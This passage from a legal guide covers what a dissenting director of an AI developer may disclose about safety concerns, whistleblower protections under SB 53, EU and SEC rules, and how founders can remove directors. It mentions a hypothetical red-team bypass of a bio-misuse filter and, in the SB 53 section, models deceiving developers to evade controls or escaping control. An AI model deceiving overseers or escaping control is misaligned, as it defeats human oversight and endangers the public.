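The court probably vacated the opinion for a procedural reason. Fox Rothschild's *Court Vacates Memorandum Opinion Under Rule 60(b)* (2015), posted two days later, explains that a party can ask the court to vacate an opinion in the interests of justice when events beyond the party's control have intervened. The date suggests that the post concerns Michael's case. The court is stricter with parties who create the problem themselves. In FindLaw's *In re IBP, Inc. Shareholders Litigation*, a judge declined to vacate an opinion for a party that had voluntarily settled. If Michael won on the ground that Fox Rothschild describes,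 the court did not need to decide whether the 2012 opinion had misstated directors' duties.

A vacated decision has no force as precedent, whether a company cites it against a leak or a dissenter cites its passages on free debate, but its reasoning can still persuade a judge. The decision relied on older Delaware cases holding that a director who acts in good faith can still be disloyal, and the 2015 order did not affect those cases. In 2016, Egan was still using the case as an example of a disloyal leak. A director should therefore expect a similar result on similar facts, but should not assume that a court will follow every sentence of the decision.

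### What a director can say to each audience

In the red-team report discussed earlier, testers got past the biological-misuse filter in 9 of 60 attempts. A director who says "developers should publish test results before a release" gives an opinion without revealing anything about the report. Saying "Testers got past our filter 15% of the time" discloses a confidential fact. "I don't think our filter is ready" is an opinion, but listeners who know the speaker is a director will infer that the tests went badly.

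Careful phrasing may not protect a director if the meaning is clear. Dickinson understood Michael to be trying to "convey a message without using specific words", and Noble looked at the substance and timing of the calls to decide what Michael was asking for.

| Audience | Opinion about the release | Confidential facts |
|---|---|---|
| Fellow directors | Yes | Yes, apart from material that a valid committee may withhold |
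| Personal lawyer | Yes | Yes, as needed for advice |
| Appointing investor | Yes | Often, if the investor has a right to fill the seat |
| Other stockholders | Yes, with wide freedom | Not without permission |
| Customers, suppliers and possible investors | Risky if meant to stop a deal the company needs | No |
| Journalists | Possible, but may reveal confidential facts | No |

#### Fellow directors and a personal lawyer

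Directors can discuss board information with one another between meetings, as Allegro's directors did before they removed their founder as chief executive. A dissenter with a worrying report should normally send it to the whole board, including the founder's allies. That gives every director the same evidence and makes it harder to accuse the dissenter of plotting.

A director who needs independent advice can show a personal lawyer the records required for it, since the lawyer has a professional duty to keep them secret. The company's own legal advice needs extra care because the privilege in it belongs to the company, and one director cannot waive it by handing the advice to outsiders.

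The director should write to the lawyer from a personal account. In *In re Information Management Services* (2013), the Court of Chancery held that executives could not claim privilege over emails they had sent to their personal lawyers from work accounts, because company policy allowed the employer to read those emails.

#### The investor who appointed the director

A director designated by an investor often works for that investor and can hardly forget board information when advising it. Delaware courts take this into account. In *Kalisman v. Friedman*, Laster wrote that when a director serves as a stockholder's designee and everyone understands the director to be its representative, the stockholder generally has access to the same information as the director.

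A director may share information with the investor that chose them but is not required to, because directors owe that investor no special loyalty. Laster and Zeberkiewicz cite *Phillips v. Insituform* (1987) for this rule. If the investor also backs a rival laboratory, sharing safety results could harm the company. Haas suggests that a director in such a conflict may need to be "walled off" from the investor or stay out of the board's discussions.

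*Icahn Partners v. deSouza* (2024) limited directors' sharing of privileged material. Carl Icahn's funds had nominated one of their employees, Andrew Teno, to the board of the gene-sequencing company Illumina, and its stockholders elected him in 2023. The funds then sued Illumina directors over the purchase of a cancer-testing company, and their complaint used privileged information from Teno. The Court of Chancery struck that information from the complaint.

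The court recognized two situations in which a director may share such material with an investor. In one, the investor has a contractual right, or enough votes, to put the director on the board. In the other, the director controls the investor or owes it fiduciary duties, as a fund manager would. Teno worked for the funds and they had nominated him, but that did not satisfy either test.

A venture fund with a contractual board seat will usually satisfy the first test, but an investor that merely recommended an independent director will not. That director would be unwise to give the investor a confidential red-team report, even though the ruling concerned privileged documents. A director who qualifies should still check the investment agreement for tighter limits and make sure that the investor keeps the report to itself and does not trade on it.

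#### Other stockholders

A director can tell other stockholders that the board is taking too much risk, propose a rule requiring outside tests, or support different candidates for the board. These stockholders cannot outvote the founder, but they may be able to refuse to provide new funding or sue on the company's behalf.

The director should build the argument on published material. If stockholders want the evidence behind the argument, they can make their own inspection demand, and the company can then redact sensitive details or require confidentiality. Passing the report to a favored stockholder bypasses those protections. At a listed company, it may also lead to insider-trading claims if anyone trades on the information.

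A dissenter may also be able to challenge a company's misleading account of the dispute. Haas describes *Sherwood v. Chan Tze Ngon* (2011), in which a board chose not to renominate a director and told stockholders about his disruptive behavior. The Court of Chancery found plausible his claim that the board's account was misleading. Stockholders might see an important difference between an unscrupulous, belligerent director and one who was tactless in fighting for a policy. The court also thought it important that directors be able to "register effective dissent". An AI company that described a safety dispute as a personality clash could face the same complaint.

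#### Customers, suppliers and possible investors

Warnings to business partners come closest to what Michael did. A director might want to tell a cloud provider that the safeguards failed, hoping it will refuse to host the model, or to urge a major customer to delay its contract. Either step could reveal secrets and interfere with business that the board had approved. Even a director who disclosed nothing could be accused of disloyalty for trying to deprive the company of a service it needs to survive.

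Sometimes the company must warn a business partner, for example because their contract requires notice of serious security flaws. The director can then ask the general counsel to confirm that management has given the warning. If management refuses to give it, the director can raise the breach of contract with the board, which is safer than calling the partner.

#### Journalists and the public

A director can usually discuss AI policy in public or comment on what the company has already published. A board policy may reserve statements about the company for its official spokespeople, so a director should make clear that they are giving a personal view. Revealing how the directors voted is riskier, because board discussions are normally confidential and doing so may disclose a release the company hasn't announced.

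Even criticism based on public information can damage a director's position. In October 2023, while on OpenAI's board, Helen Toner co-wrote a research paper that compared the company's approach to releases unfavorably with Anthropic's. The New York Times reported that Altman reprimanded her and told colleagues that the paper could harm OpenAI. At a founder-controlled company, the founder may respond by removing the director.

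### Publishing evidence that a model is dangerous

The case is hardest when a director wants to publish confidential test results to protect people outside the company. Suppose the board has seen the 9-in-60 result, heard the dissenter and voted four to one to release the model next week. The dissenter believes the model could help someone make a biological weapon and plans to post the report online.

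*Shocking*, *Kalisman* and *Icahn* arose from disputes among investors and managers, and none settles this question. Morris James' *Court Of Chancery Explains A Director's Duty Of Loyalty While Objecting To Policy* stresses that the information Michael leaked "was not about any wrongdoing", which limits how far his case applies to a leak that does expose wrongdoing.

#### The argument that loyalty permits publication

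A director owes loyalty to the company, whose interests may differ from its founder's. A leak that delayed the release might cost the company a few months' revenue but spare it the lawsuits and government action that would follow a mass-casualty attack. Noble acknowledged that a loyal director may support a policy that harms the company in the short term if the future benefits are greater. Michael had put his company's survival at risk, whereas this director would be trying to protect the company.

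The director's case for disclosure is stronger if the release would break the law. A court should be reluctant to protect a secret kept mainly to hide a violation. The rule against disclosure for personal gain, as Egan states it, also does not cover a director who gains nothing from the leak.

Directors of a public benefit corporation must also weigh harm to outsiders, so a director there can add that publication might be the only way to warn potential victims in time.

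#### The argument that it does not

Laster and Zeberkiewicz emphasize that directors exercise the board's decision-making power collectively. If the majority studied the evidence and made a lawful decision, a director who publishes the report to defeat that decision is claiming a power that no individual director has. Noble said that a director who threatens the company's survival to impose a personal view of its best interests is not acting loyally. The founder's allies may also sincerely believe that a delay would hurt the company more than the release would.

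The harm from publication is also easier to prove than the benefit, because customers may cancel at once, but nobody can know whether an attack would otherwise have happened. The report might show attackers how to defeat the filter, and the director cannot undo its publication. If directors could publish whenever they felt sure of a danger, managers would have another reason to keep test results from boards, and the next dissenter would have less evidence.

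These objections still apply if the company is a public benefit corporation. The statute does not expressly allow a director who disagrees with how the board balances interests to disclose the company's secrets.

#### Which argument is stronger

When a release is lawful and an informed board has approved it, the argument against publication is stronger under Delaware law. The argument for publication is strongest when the release is clearly illegal, the danger is immediate, and the director has already taken the matter to the board and the authorities. Even then, the director should disclose only that the danger exists and leave out anything that would help an attacker. A director who publishes should expect to defend the decision in court and could be found disloyal even if the warning was correct.

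Before taking that risk, the director can ask the board to publish the result. A short statement that the model failed a named test, leaving out the method, would give the public most of what it needs. The founder may prefer that to a dispute over a leak, especially if the company has promised to publish its safety findings.

#### Where English and EU law differ

English law is more open to disclosures in the public interest. In *Lion Laboratories v. Evans* (1984), former employees gave a newspaper internal documents that cast doubt on a device the police used to measure alcohol in drivers' breath. The Court of Appeal lifted an order against publication because an inaccurate device could lead to wrongful convictions, and it did not require proof of misconduct by the manufacturer. The same reasoning could plausibly apply to a dangerous AI model, but the former employees were not directors,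 and a court might expect more restraint from a director because of a director's duties.

The EU's Trade Secrets Directive (2016) protects people who reveal misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity to protect the general public interest. That would help a director more if the release were illegal than if it were only reckless. National company law may still impose severe penalties. In Germany, a supervisory board member of a listed company who discloses a company secret without authorization can face up to two years in prison.

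### What a director risks by disclosing

#### A lawsuit by the company

The company can sue for breach of loyalty and seek an injunction, which is most useful before publication. It has to prove the breach, since Delaware courts presume that directors are loyal. If it does, the court has wide discretion over damages and usually resolves uncertainty about the amount against the disloyal director. Michael paid no damages because the company could not trace a loss to his leak. A director whose published report caused customers to cancel contracts within days would have a much weaker defense.

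#### Legal costs and insurance

Directors normally expect the company to cover their legal costs, and Section 145 of the DGCL allows this for a director who acted in good faith and reasonably believed that the conduct was in, or not opposed to, the company's best interests. When the company sues the director, it may cover only the director's expenses. If the court finds the director liable to the company, the company may cover those expenses only if the court decides that this would be fair. The company must reimburse a director who wins on the merits.

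Many bylaws also require the company to pay a director's legal costs as the case proceeds, if the director promises to repay them should he or she not qualify for indemnification. Under section 145(f), the board generally cannot withdraw a right in the charter or bylaws after the conduct that led to the suit. Before speaking out, a director should check for this right and read the company's liability insurance policy, because many policies exclude claims the company brings against its own directors.

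#### Trade-secret claims

The company may also claim that the director disclosed a trade secret. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act (2016), a trade secret is information that has economic value because it is secret and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. Test methods and details of a filter could easily qualify. The bare fact that the model failed a test less clearly qualifies, though the company could argue that competitors would learn something from it.

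A court can order the director to stop disclosing the information and to pay for the company's losses. If the disclosure was willful and malicious, the court can add up to twice that amount. The act protects certain confidential disclosures made to government officials or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law, but it does not protect a director who posts the same document online.

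## Reporting to regulators, and the legal protection a director has

A director who cannot safely publish evidence of a danger may still be able to report it confidentially to a public authority. In the United States, the law often allows this, at least if the release seems illegal. But it usually does not protect the director afterwards, because most whistleblower laws protect employees, and an outside director, who has no job at the company, usually does not count as one.

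Whistleblower laws typically forbid an employer to dismiss, demote or otherwise punish a worker for reporting. An outside director has more reason to fear being sued for breach of confidentiality or losing the board seat, and employment laws seldom prevent either. A director who is also an employee has more protection, but it mainly covers their job.

In *Clackamas Gastroenterology Associates v. Wells* (2003), the US Supreme Court looked mainly at whether an organization controlled a person's work, not just at their title, to decide whether they were an employee. The case was about disability discrimination and involved doctors who were also directors of their clinic. Outside directors supervise a company's managers rather than work under them, so few would count as employees under the Court's test.

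### California's SB 53

California's law on frontier AI, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Some of its duties apply only to "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

#### Who may report, and to whom

SB 53 protects a "covered employee", meaning an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An outside director also oversees that risk but is not an employee. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, legislators removed contractors from the protection while amending the bill, which makes it harder to argue that "employee" should include other people who serve the company.

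A covered employee may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate the problem. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information shows either a violation of SB 53's rules for developers or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

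The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that all employees are protected when they report violations of the act, but only covered employees are protected when they report a catastrophic risk that involves no violation. A covered employee who sues over retaliation must first show that the report contributed to the retaliation. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

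An outside director has none of these protections, but SB 53 does not stop a director from writing to the attorney general. Any member of the public can also report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, outside a test and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The red-team result discussed earlier, 9 successes in 60 attempts, is a warning but does not qualify as an incident.

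#### Internal reports that must reach directors

A large developer must give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting safety concerns. It must share their reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If an employee accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company does not have to share that report with the accused person.

SB 53 can help a minority director at a founder-controlled company. If a safety engineer reports that the founder suppressed a test result, the company must show the report to the other directors but need not show it to the founder. However, SB 53 does not forbid the company to tell the founder. The engineer's anonymity therefore matters, and a director should not try to work out who wrote the report.

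A quarter is also a long wait when a release is weeks away, so a director can ask the general counsel to forward reports as they arrive, using the inspection right if necessary. Some employees may prefer to approach a director in person. It is uncertain whether SB 53 would protect them, because a single director may not count as a person with authority over an employee. An employee who addresses the whole board has a stronger claim to protection, because the board supervises everyone who works for the company.

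#### False statements about risk

SB 53 bars all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about their models' catastrophic risks or how they manage those risks. A large developer also may not mislead the public about whether it follows its frontier safety framework. By the time it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results.

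A director can compare the draft summary with the red-team report. If the draft calls the biological-misuse filter effective and omits the testers' successes, the director can warn the board in writing that the company may be about to break the law. SB 53 excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A company that ignored such a warning would find it harder to use that excuse.

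Only the attorney general can sue for SB 53's civil penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. The Assembly analysis puts the earlier maximum at $10 million. The penalty applies only to large developers, so a start-up with less revenue could break the law by making a false statement and owe nothing under this provision.

### New York and Illinois

Neither New York's nor Illinois's frontier AI law was in force in December 2026. Both take effect on January 1, 2027.

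New York's governor signed the final version of the state's AI safety law in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Like SB 53, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires large developers to follow their published frameworks and bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It has no whistleblower section, although earlier drafts did, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* points out. A director can still send evidence of a violation to the attorney general, who enforces the main penalties, or report a critical safety incident to a new office in the Department of Financial Services.

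Employees in New York have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, section 740 of the Labor Law, which covers substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety as well as violations of law. The law also protects some independent contractors. A paid outside director could claim to be one, but a court would have to read the term more broadly than usual to agree.

Illinois followed California more closely. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed its law on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copies SB 53's definition of a covered employee and its rule on sharing internal reports with directors. It adds the state's emergency management agency to the authorities an employee may approach. But the act creates no private right to sue, so an employee who suffers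 retaliation would probably have to use Illinois's older Whistleblower Act.

In Illinois, the duty to follow a published framework and the requirement for an annual independent audit both start on January 1, 2028. The ban on misleading statements is not subject to that delay. The auditor must describe any material departure from the act's requirements, which would give directors evidence from outside the founder's staff.

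Federal action could still displace all three state laws. In December 2025, President Trump signed an order telling agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider onerous (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, but Congress can override one. In June 2026, two House members released a draft bill that would override state laws on developing AI models, for three years (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A director should check that a state law is still in force before relying on it.

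### The proposed federal whistleblower law

In May 2025, six senators introduced a bill to protect people who report dangers from AI. It was still pending on November 5, 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), although Senator Chuck Grassley had tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to introduce it again. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts that the new Democratic majorities will press for laws on frontier model safety, but describes the prospects as uncertain while a Republican is president.

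The stated purpose of the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, is to prohibit "employment discrimination" against whistleblowers. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors who report violations of federal law or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger, so it could protect someone who reports a lawful release.

An outside director might claim to be an independent contractor, because US tax law generally treats directors' fees as self-employment income. But that argument may fail even if the bill passes. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) warn in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the bill could leave out evaluators contracted to test frontier models, whose work is much closer to ordinary contracting than a director's. They also found a gap in its protection for employees who report violations of state AI laws.

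### Reporting to the Securities and Exchange Commission

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces the federal laws on selling and trading securities, such as company stock. It has no general authority over dangerous products, so a director has to connect the safety problem to a possible violation of those laws.

The most likely link between a dangerous release and securities law is a misleading statement to investors. Suppose the company tells investors that it never releases a model that has failed a test in its framework, and the board then waives the biological-misuse threshold. The director could report the statement to the SEC if a reasonable investor would consider the waiver important. If the company had told investors about the failed test and the decision to release anyway, the release might be just as dangerous, but there would be no obvious securities violation.

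Private companies can break these laws too, because the rules against fraud apply to private sales of stock. In 2018, the SEC accused Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of the private blood-testing company Theranos, of raising more than $700 million with false claims about its technology. Holmes controlled the company through shares with extra votes, and she gave up that control in a settlement with the SEC, without admitting wrongdoing.

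#### The ban on impeding reports

SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede an individual from contacting SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing a confidentiality agreement. If a director contacts the staff about a possible violation, the rule also allows the staff to speak with the director without the consent of the company's lawyers. The ban on enforcing confidentiality agreements does not cover certain legally privileged information, so a director should not send the SEC the company's legal advice without consulting a personal lawyer.

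The SEC has enforced the rule against private companies. In 2023, Monolith Resources, an energy and technology company, paid $225,000 over separation agreements that made departing employees give up whistleblower awards. In 2024, The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had asked the SEC to investigate agreements at OpenAI that they said discouraged staff from going to regulators. An agreement that made a director ask the board for permission before contacting the SEC would probably violate the rule.

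The rule makes reporting easier, but it does not guarantee that a director will stay on the board. The Dodd-Frank Act, which created the SEC's whistleblower program in 2010, bans retaliation in the "terms and conditions of employment", so it generally does not protect an outside director.

A separate criminal law, section 1513(e) of Title 18 of the US Code, protects more people, including outside directors. It prohibits intentionally harming anyone, including by interfering with their livelihood, in retaliation for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a possible federal offense. But only prosecutors can enforce it, and it would not cover a report that a company had broken only a state AI law.

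#### Awards for directors

The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. Its rules limit a director's eligibility for an award if someone else told the director about the alleged misconduct, or if the director learned of it through the company's procedures for finding violations. The restriction would normally cover an employee complaint that reached the board through SB 53's quarterly reporting, but it might not apply to a director who personally noticed that a prospectus contradicted a red-team report.

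Even when the restriction applies, a director can receive an award in any of three situations:

- The director reasonably believes that a report is necessary to prevent conduct likely to cause substantial financial injury to the company or its investors.
- The director reasonably believes that the company is acting in a way that will impede an investigation.
- At least 120 days have passed since the director told the audit committee, the chief legal officer or the chief compliance officer, or since the director learned of the matter in circumstances suggesting that they already knew.

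In 2015, the SEC made its first award to a company officer under the 120-day exception, paying between $475,000 and $575,000. Few companies will delay a release for 120 days. The first exception works faster, but it concerns harm to investors, so a director would have to explain how the misconduct threatens investors' money as well as the public. These limits affect only awards, so a director who does not want one can report immediately.

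### Immunity for disclosing trade secrets

Section 1833(b) of Title 18, part of the Defend Trade Secrets Act, protects any "individual", so an outside director qualifies. It gives immunity from civil and criminal liability under federal and state trade-secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers disclosures in documents filed under seal in a lawsuit or other proceeding.

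The director needs to suspect a violation but does not need to prove it before reporting. A note to the California attorney general saying "this model is too dangerous to release" is not clearly protected. The director would be safer writing that the company has breached a named provision of its framework, that SB 53 requires the company to follow the framework, and that the attached two pages contain the evidence.

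The immunity applies only to trade-secret law, so the company could still sue for breach of contract or breach of the duty of loyalty. A court might well refuse to enforce an agreement that forbids someone to report a crime, but the statute does not require it to. The immunity also does not cover obtaining documents unlawfully, such as by breaking into a colleague's account.

A director may also have to prove that the immunity applies. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company's employee took boxes of documents from the office and gave them to his lawyer. He cited the immunity and asked a federal court in Massachusetts to dismiss the company's trade-secret claim. The court refused at that early stage because it could not yet tell whether he had taken the documents only to report a violation. A director should therefore take only the pages that bear on the suspected violation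 and keep a list of everything given to the lawyer or an official.

### Directors under EU law

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who report a breach they learned of through their work. It expressly covers members of a company's management or supervisory board, "including non-executive members", as well as shareholders. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has applied this protection to people who report violations of the act.

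To qualify, a director must reasonably believe the information is true and concerns a breach the directive covers. The director can report inside the company or directly to an authority, including the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the most capable general-purpose models. The directive bans all retaliation and generally requires the company to prove that any harmful treatment had another cause. A director who reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach is also not liable for breaking a duty of secrecy. That should protect a German supervisory board member from the criminal penalty for disclosing company secrets, if the report meets the directive's conditions.

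The directive also protects some public disclosures. A director may go public if they reported to an authority and it did not take appropriate action in time, normally within three months. The director need not report first if they reasonably believe the breach is an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, for example because the damage would be irreversible. A company's release of a model's weights might meet this test.

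A director of a US company may benefit little from these rules. The AI Act covers American developers that offer their models in the EU, so a director in San Francisco can report such a developer to the AI Office. But EU countries put the directive into effect through their own laws, which a US court is unlikely to apply to a dispute inside a Delaware corporation. The protection is most useful to directors of European companies or subsidiaries. Even in those cases, national courts may have to decide whether a shareholder vote to remove a director counts as retaliation.

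### Illegal releases and reckless ones

The same test result can give a director strong grounds for a report or almost none, depending on how the company wrote its framework. Suppose a large California developer plans to release the model from the red-team example.

In one version of the case, the company's published framework requires the testers' success rate to be below 5%, and the measured rate is 15%. Releasing the model would violate the framework and therefore SB 53. The director can send the evidence to the attorney general and should have trade-secret immunity for doing so. If the company has told investors it follows the framework, the director may also have something to report to the SEC.

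In the other version, the framework requires senior officers only to "consider" red-team results before a release. They read the results, discuss them for an hour and approve the release. The company has kept its promise, so an outside director who goes to the attorney general has no violation to report. The trade-secret immunity then probably does not apply, and the director's report could breach the duty of confidentiality. The employee who ran the test may have more protection than the director, because a covered employee could still report the danger itself if it is specific and substantial enough to meet SB 53's definition.

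A founder may also be able to avoid violating the company's framework by changing it before the release. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework and gives it 30 days to publish a material change with a justification, so the founder could weaken the 5% rule one day and release the model the next. The director could argue that the company was still bound by the published version, or that leaving the old promise on its website misled the public, but no court appears to have decided either point. A director who expects such a change should save a dated copy of the framework and ask whether anyone plans to amend it.

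If the company publishes a false summary that hides the 15% result, the summary may be illegal, and the director can report it even though the framework permitted the release.

A reckless release is less likely to be lawful in the EU. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, such as serious threats to public health or safety, whatever they have committed to in their own frameworks. A director could therefore argue that releasing the model with a weak filter breaches the Act. The Whistleblower Directive also covers reports of conduct that defeats the purpose of an EU rule without openly breaking it. In the UK, the Employment Rights Act 1996 protects reports that someone's health or safety is in danger even if the company has broken no law, but only for "workers", a term that may not include a non-executive director.

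### Who could act before a release

Most authorities a US director might approach can punish a company more easily than they can stop a release. The table covers the main ones as of December 2026.

| Authority | Before a release | After a release |
|---|---|---|
| California attorney general | Can sue over a breach that has already happened, and might seek an order against a planned one | Can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
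| California Office of Emergency Services | Receives confidential summaries of risks from internal use, but cannot block a release under SB 53 | Receives incident reports |
| SEC | Can act against misleading statements to investors or delay a public stock offering | Can seek penalties and court orders |
| US Commerce Department | May restrict a model through export controls | May do the same for a model already in use |
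| European Commission's AI Office | Can request information and, in some cases, test a model or seek limits on its availability in the EU | Can also seek a model's withdrawal |

In California, the director's best chance before a release is to find a duty that the company has already broken. If its framework requires an outside review before officers decide on a release, and they decided without one, the company broke that duty the day they decided. The attorney general might also use the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a court stop someone who "proposes to engage" in an unlawful business practice. Its use against a planned breach of SB 53 is untested, and the attorney general's office would have to act within days.

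From January 2027, a large developer may not deploy a frontier model in New York or Illinois without a current disclosure statement on file with that state. A director can ask whether the company has filed one. The penalty for not filing is only $1,000 a day, so the requirement is unlikely to delay a determined founder.

The federal government showed in June 2026 that it can restrict a model quickly. Lau, Frame and Lennett report that the government used export controls to make Anthropic end public access to two models and asked OpenAI to limit the rollout of another to vetted partners. Members of Congress questioned the legal basis for the controls on Anthropic, and the Commerce Department rescinded them by the end of the month. An executive order that month asked developers to submit advanced models for government review up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. The review is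 voluntary, but a director can propose that the board agree to it. The founder's allies might accept this more readily than a delay. If the board agreed, government testers would see the model without the director having to disclose anything.

Congress has considered stronger powers. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes one bill that would create a framework for testing models before deployment and another that would require developers to be able to shut down their most powerful systems. Neither appears to have become law by December 2026.

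A congressional committee may nevertheless become a useful place to report concerns. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and that their incoming committee leaders have promised to investigate AI companies. A committee can subpoena a director, who is then legally required to answer and has a much better defense against a claim of breaching confidentiality. But an investigation usually takes months, so it is more likely to affect a later release than one planned for next week.

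## How a controller can remove or bypass the director

A founder with most of the votes can usually remove a dissenting director long before any authority acts on the director's warning. Section 141(k) of the Delaware Code lets holders of a majority of the shares that elect the board remove any director "with or without cause". If some shares carry extra votes, section 212 bases that majority on votes instead of shares, so a founder who owns a tenth of the stock but casts 92% of the votes can remove a director alone.

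### How quickly a founder can act

The founder does not have to give a reason, hold a hearing or warn the director. Under section 228, unless the charter says otherwise, stockholders with enough votes can act by signing a written consent and delivering it to the company. A founder can use one consent to remove the director and, unless the company's rules leave vacancies to the board, name a replacement. The company must promptly notify the stockholders who did not sign, but only after the removal has taken effect.

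Many listed companies' charters forbid stockholders from acting by written consent, so the founder needs a stockholders' meeting to remove the director. The meeting requires at least ten days' notice. Until the vote, the director keeps the seat and can still request documents and argue against the release.

The other directors cannot remove a colleague. Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation* explains that the Court of Chancery confirmed this in *Kurz v. Holbrook* (2010), when it struck down a bylaw that would have shrunk the board and pushed out sitting directors. Even a founder with extra votes in the boardroom, as Mira Murati reportedly has at Thinking Machines Lab, would need enough stockholder votes to remove a director.

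### Seats with more protection

#### Staggered terms

A company can have a classified, or staggered, board, which divides directors into two or three groups whose terms end in different years. With three groups, each director normally serves three years. Stockholders can remove a director from a classified board only for cause unless the charter says otherwise. This protects every minority director, including independent directors without an investor's backing.

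Companies adopt staggered board terms mostly to resist takeovers, since the terms prevent a hostile buyer from replacing the whole board at one annual meeting (*Delaware Court Invalidates Commonly Used Corporate Classified Board Provision*, 2016). A founder who controls the votes has less need of that defense, so a dissenting director cannot count on having a staggered term.

The founder may also be able to end the protection. If the staggered terms come from a bylaw, a founder with a voting majority can usually repeal it. If they come from the charter, the founder also needs a board vote, which allies on the board can supply. In *Roven v. Cotter* (1988), a director one year into a three-year term sued to stop a change that would have allowed his immediate removal without cause, and the Delaware Court of Chancery refused to block it.

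Only companies with staggered terms or cumulative voting can use their charters to protect directors from removal without cause (Richards, Layton & Finger, 2016). VAALCO Energy, whose directors all stood for election every year, had such a provision anyway. When some stockholders set out to remove directors, its board announced that any attempt would be void. Laster struck down the provision in December 2015, according to Jones Day's *Delaware Court of Chancery Invalidates For Cause Removal Requirement for Unclassified* (2016).

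A bylaw also cannot raise the number of votes needed to remove a director. In *Frechter v. Zier* (2017), the court rejected a bylaw at the diet company Nutrisystem that required a two-thirds vote. But Mondaq's *Chancery Strikes Bylaw Requiring Two Thirds Stockholder Vote to Remove Director* notes that the court considered only the bylaws, so a two-thirds rule in a charter might be valid.

#### Cumulative voting

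Cumulative voting lets stockholders give all their votes to one candidate. If a company is filling five seats, the owner of 100 ordinary shares has 500 votes, and any group with more than a sixth of the voting power can elect one director.

If a Delaware company has cumulative voting, section 141(k) prevents stockholders from removing a single director without cause when the votes against removal would be enough to elect that director. Investors with 39% of the votes could therefore keep a dissenter on a five-person board, but investors with 8% could not. The rule does not apply if the founder removes the whole board at once, though the investors with 39% could then elect the dissenter again. Delaware companies have cumulative voting only if their charters provide for it, while California generally requires private companies to allow it.

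#### Seats that belong to one class of stock

If the charter lets one class of stock elect a director, only that class can remove the director without cause. This mainly helps a designated director. Suppose a venture fund owns most of the Series A preferred stock and the charter lets Series A fill one seat. The founder can't use votes from other stock to remove that director without cause, even if those votes make up 92% of the company's total votes.

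A class-elected director's protection depends on who owns the class. A fund that wants the release to go ahead can remove its own director as easily as a founder can remove an independent one. The founder might also buy enough of the class to control the seat. Preferred stock usually converts into common stock when a company goes public, which ends the class's right to fill the seat.

### What counts as cause

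The DGCL does not define cause. In *Campbell v. Loew's* (1957), the Court of Chancery held that directors had not given cause for removal by seeking control or failing to cooperate with the president's program, but said that a planned scheme of harassment could be cause. By that standard, a director does not give cause by voting against a release or asking for the red-team report, but leaking the report probably would be cause.

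*Campbell* also requires that the director receive specific charges, adequate notice, and a full opportunity to answer, including a chance to present a defense to the stockholders before they vote. The founder may still cast the deciding votes, but a court can later rule that the charges did not amount to cause.

A leak could also expose a class-elected director to removal, because the special rule for class seats covers only removal *without* cause. On the statute's wording, a founder with a majority of all the votes could remove the Series A director for cause even if every Series A holder objected.

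### Removal by a court

The Court of Chancery can also remove a director whom the founder cannot outvote. Section 225(c), which Counsel Stack reproduces, sets these conditions:

- A court has already convicted the director of a felony connected with the office, or has ruled in an earlier case that the director breached the duty of loyalty to the company.
- The company, or a stockholder acting on its behalf, brings a new case asking for removal.
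- The Court of Chancery finds that the director did not act in good faith, and that removal is necessary to prevent irreparable harm to the company.

Shocking Technologies asked the court to remove Simon Michael in the same lawsuit that accused him of disloyalty, arguing that a court of equity had inherent power to do so. Noble dismissed that request in April 2012. He did not decide whether the power exists, though he cited "significant authority" that it does not, and he thought the dispute too ordinary to justify using it. Morris James' *Court Of Chancery Discusses Director Removal Statute* concluded that a company would find it very hard to remove a director this way.

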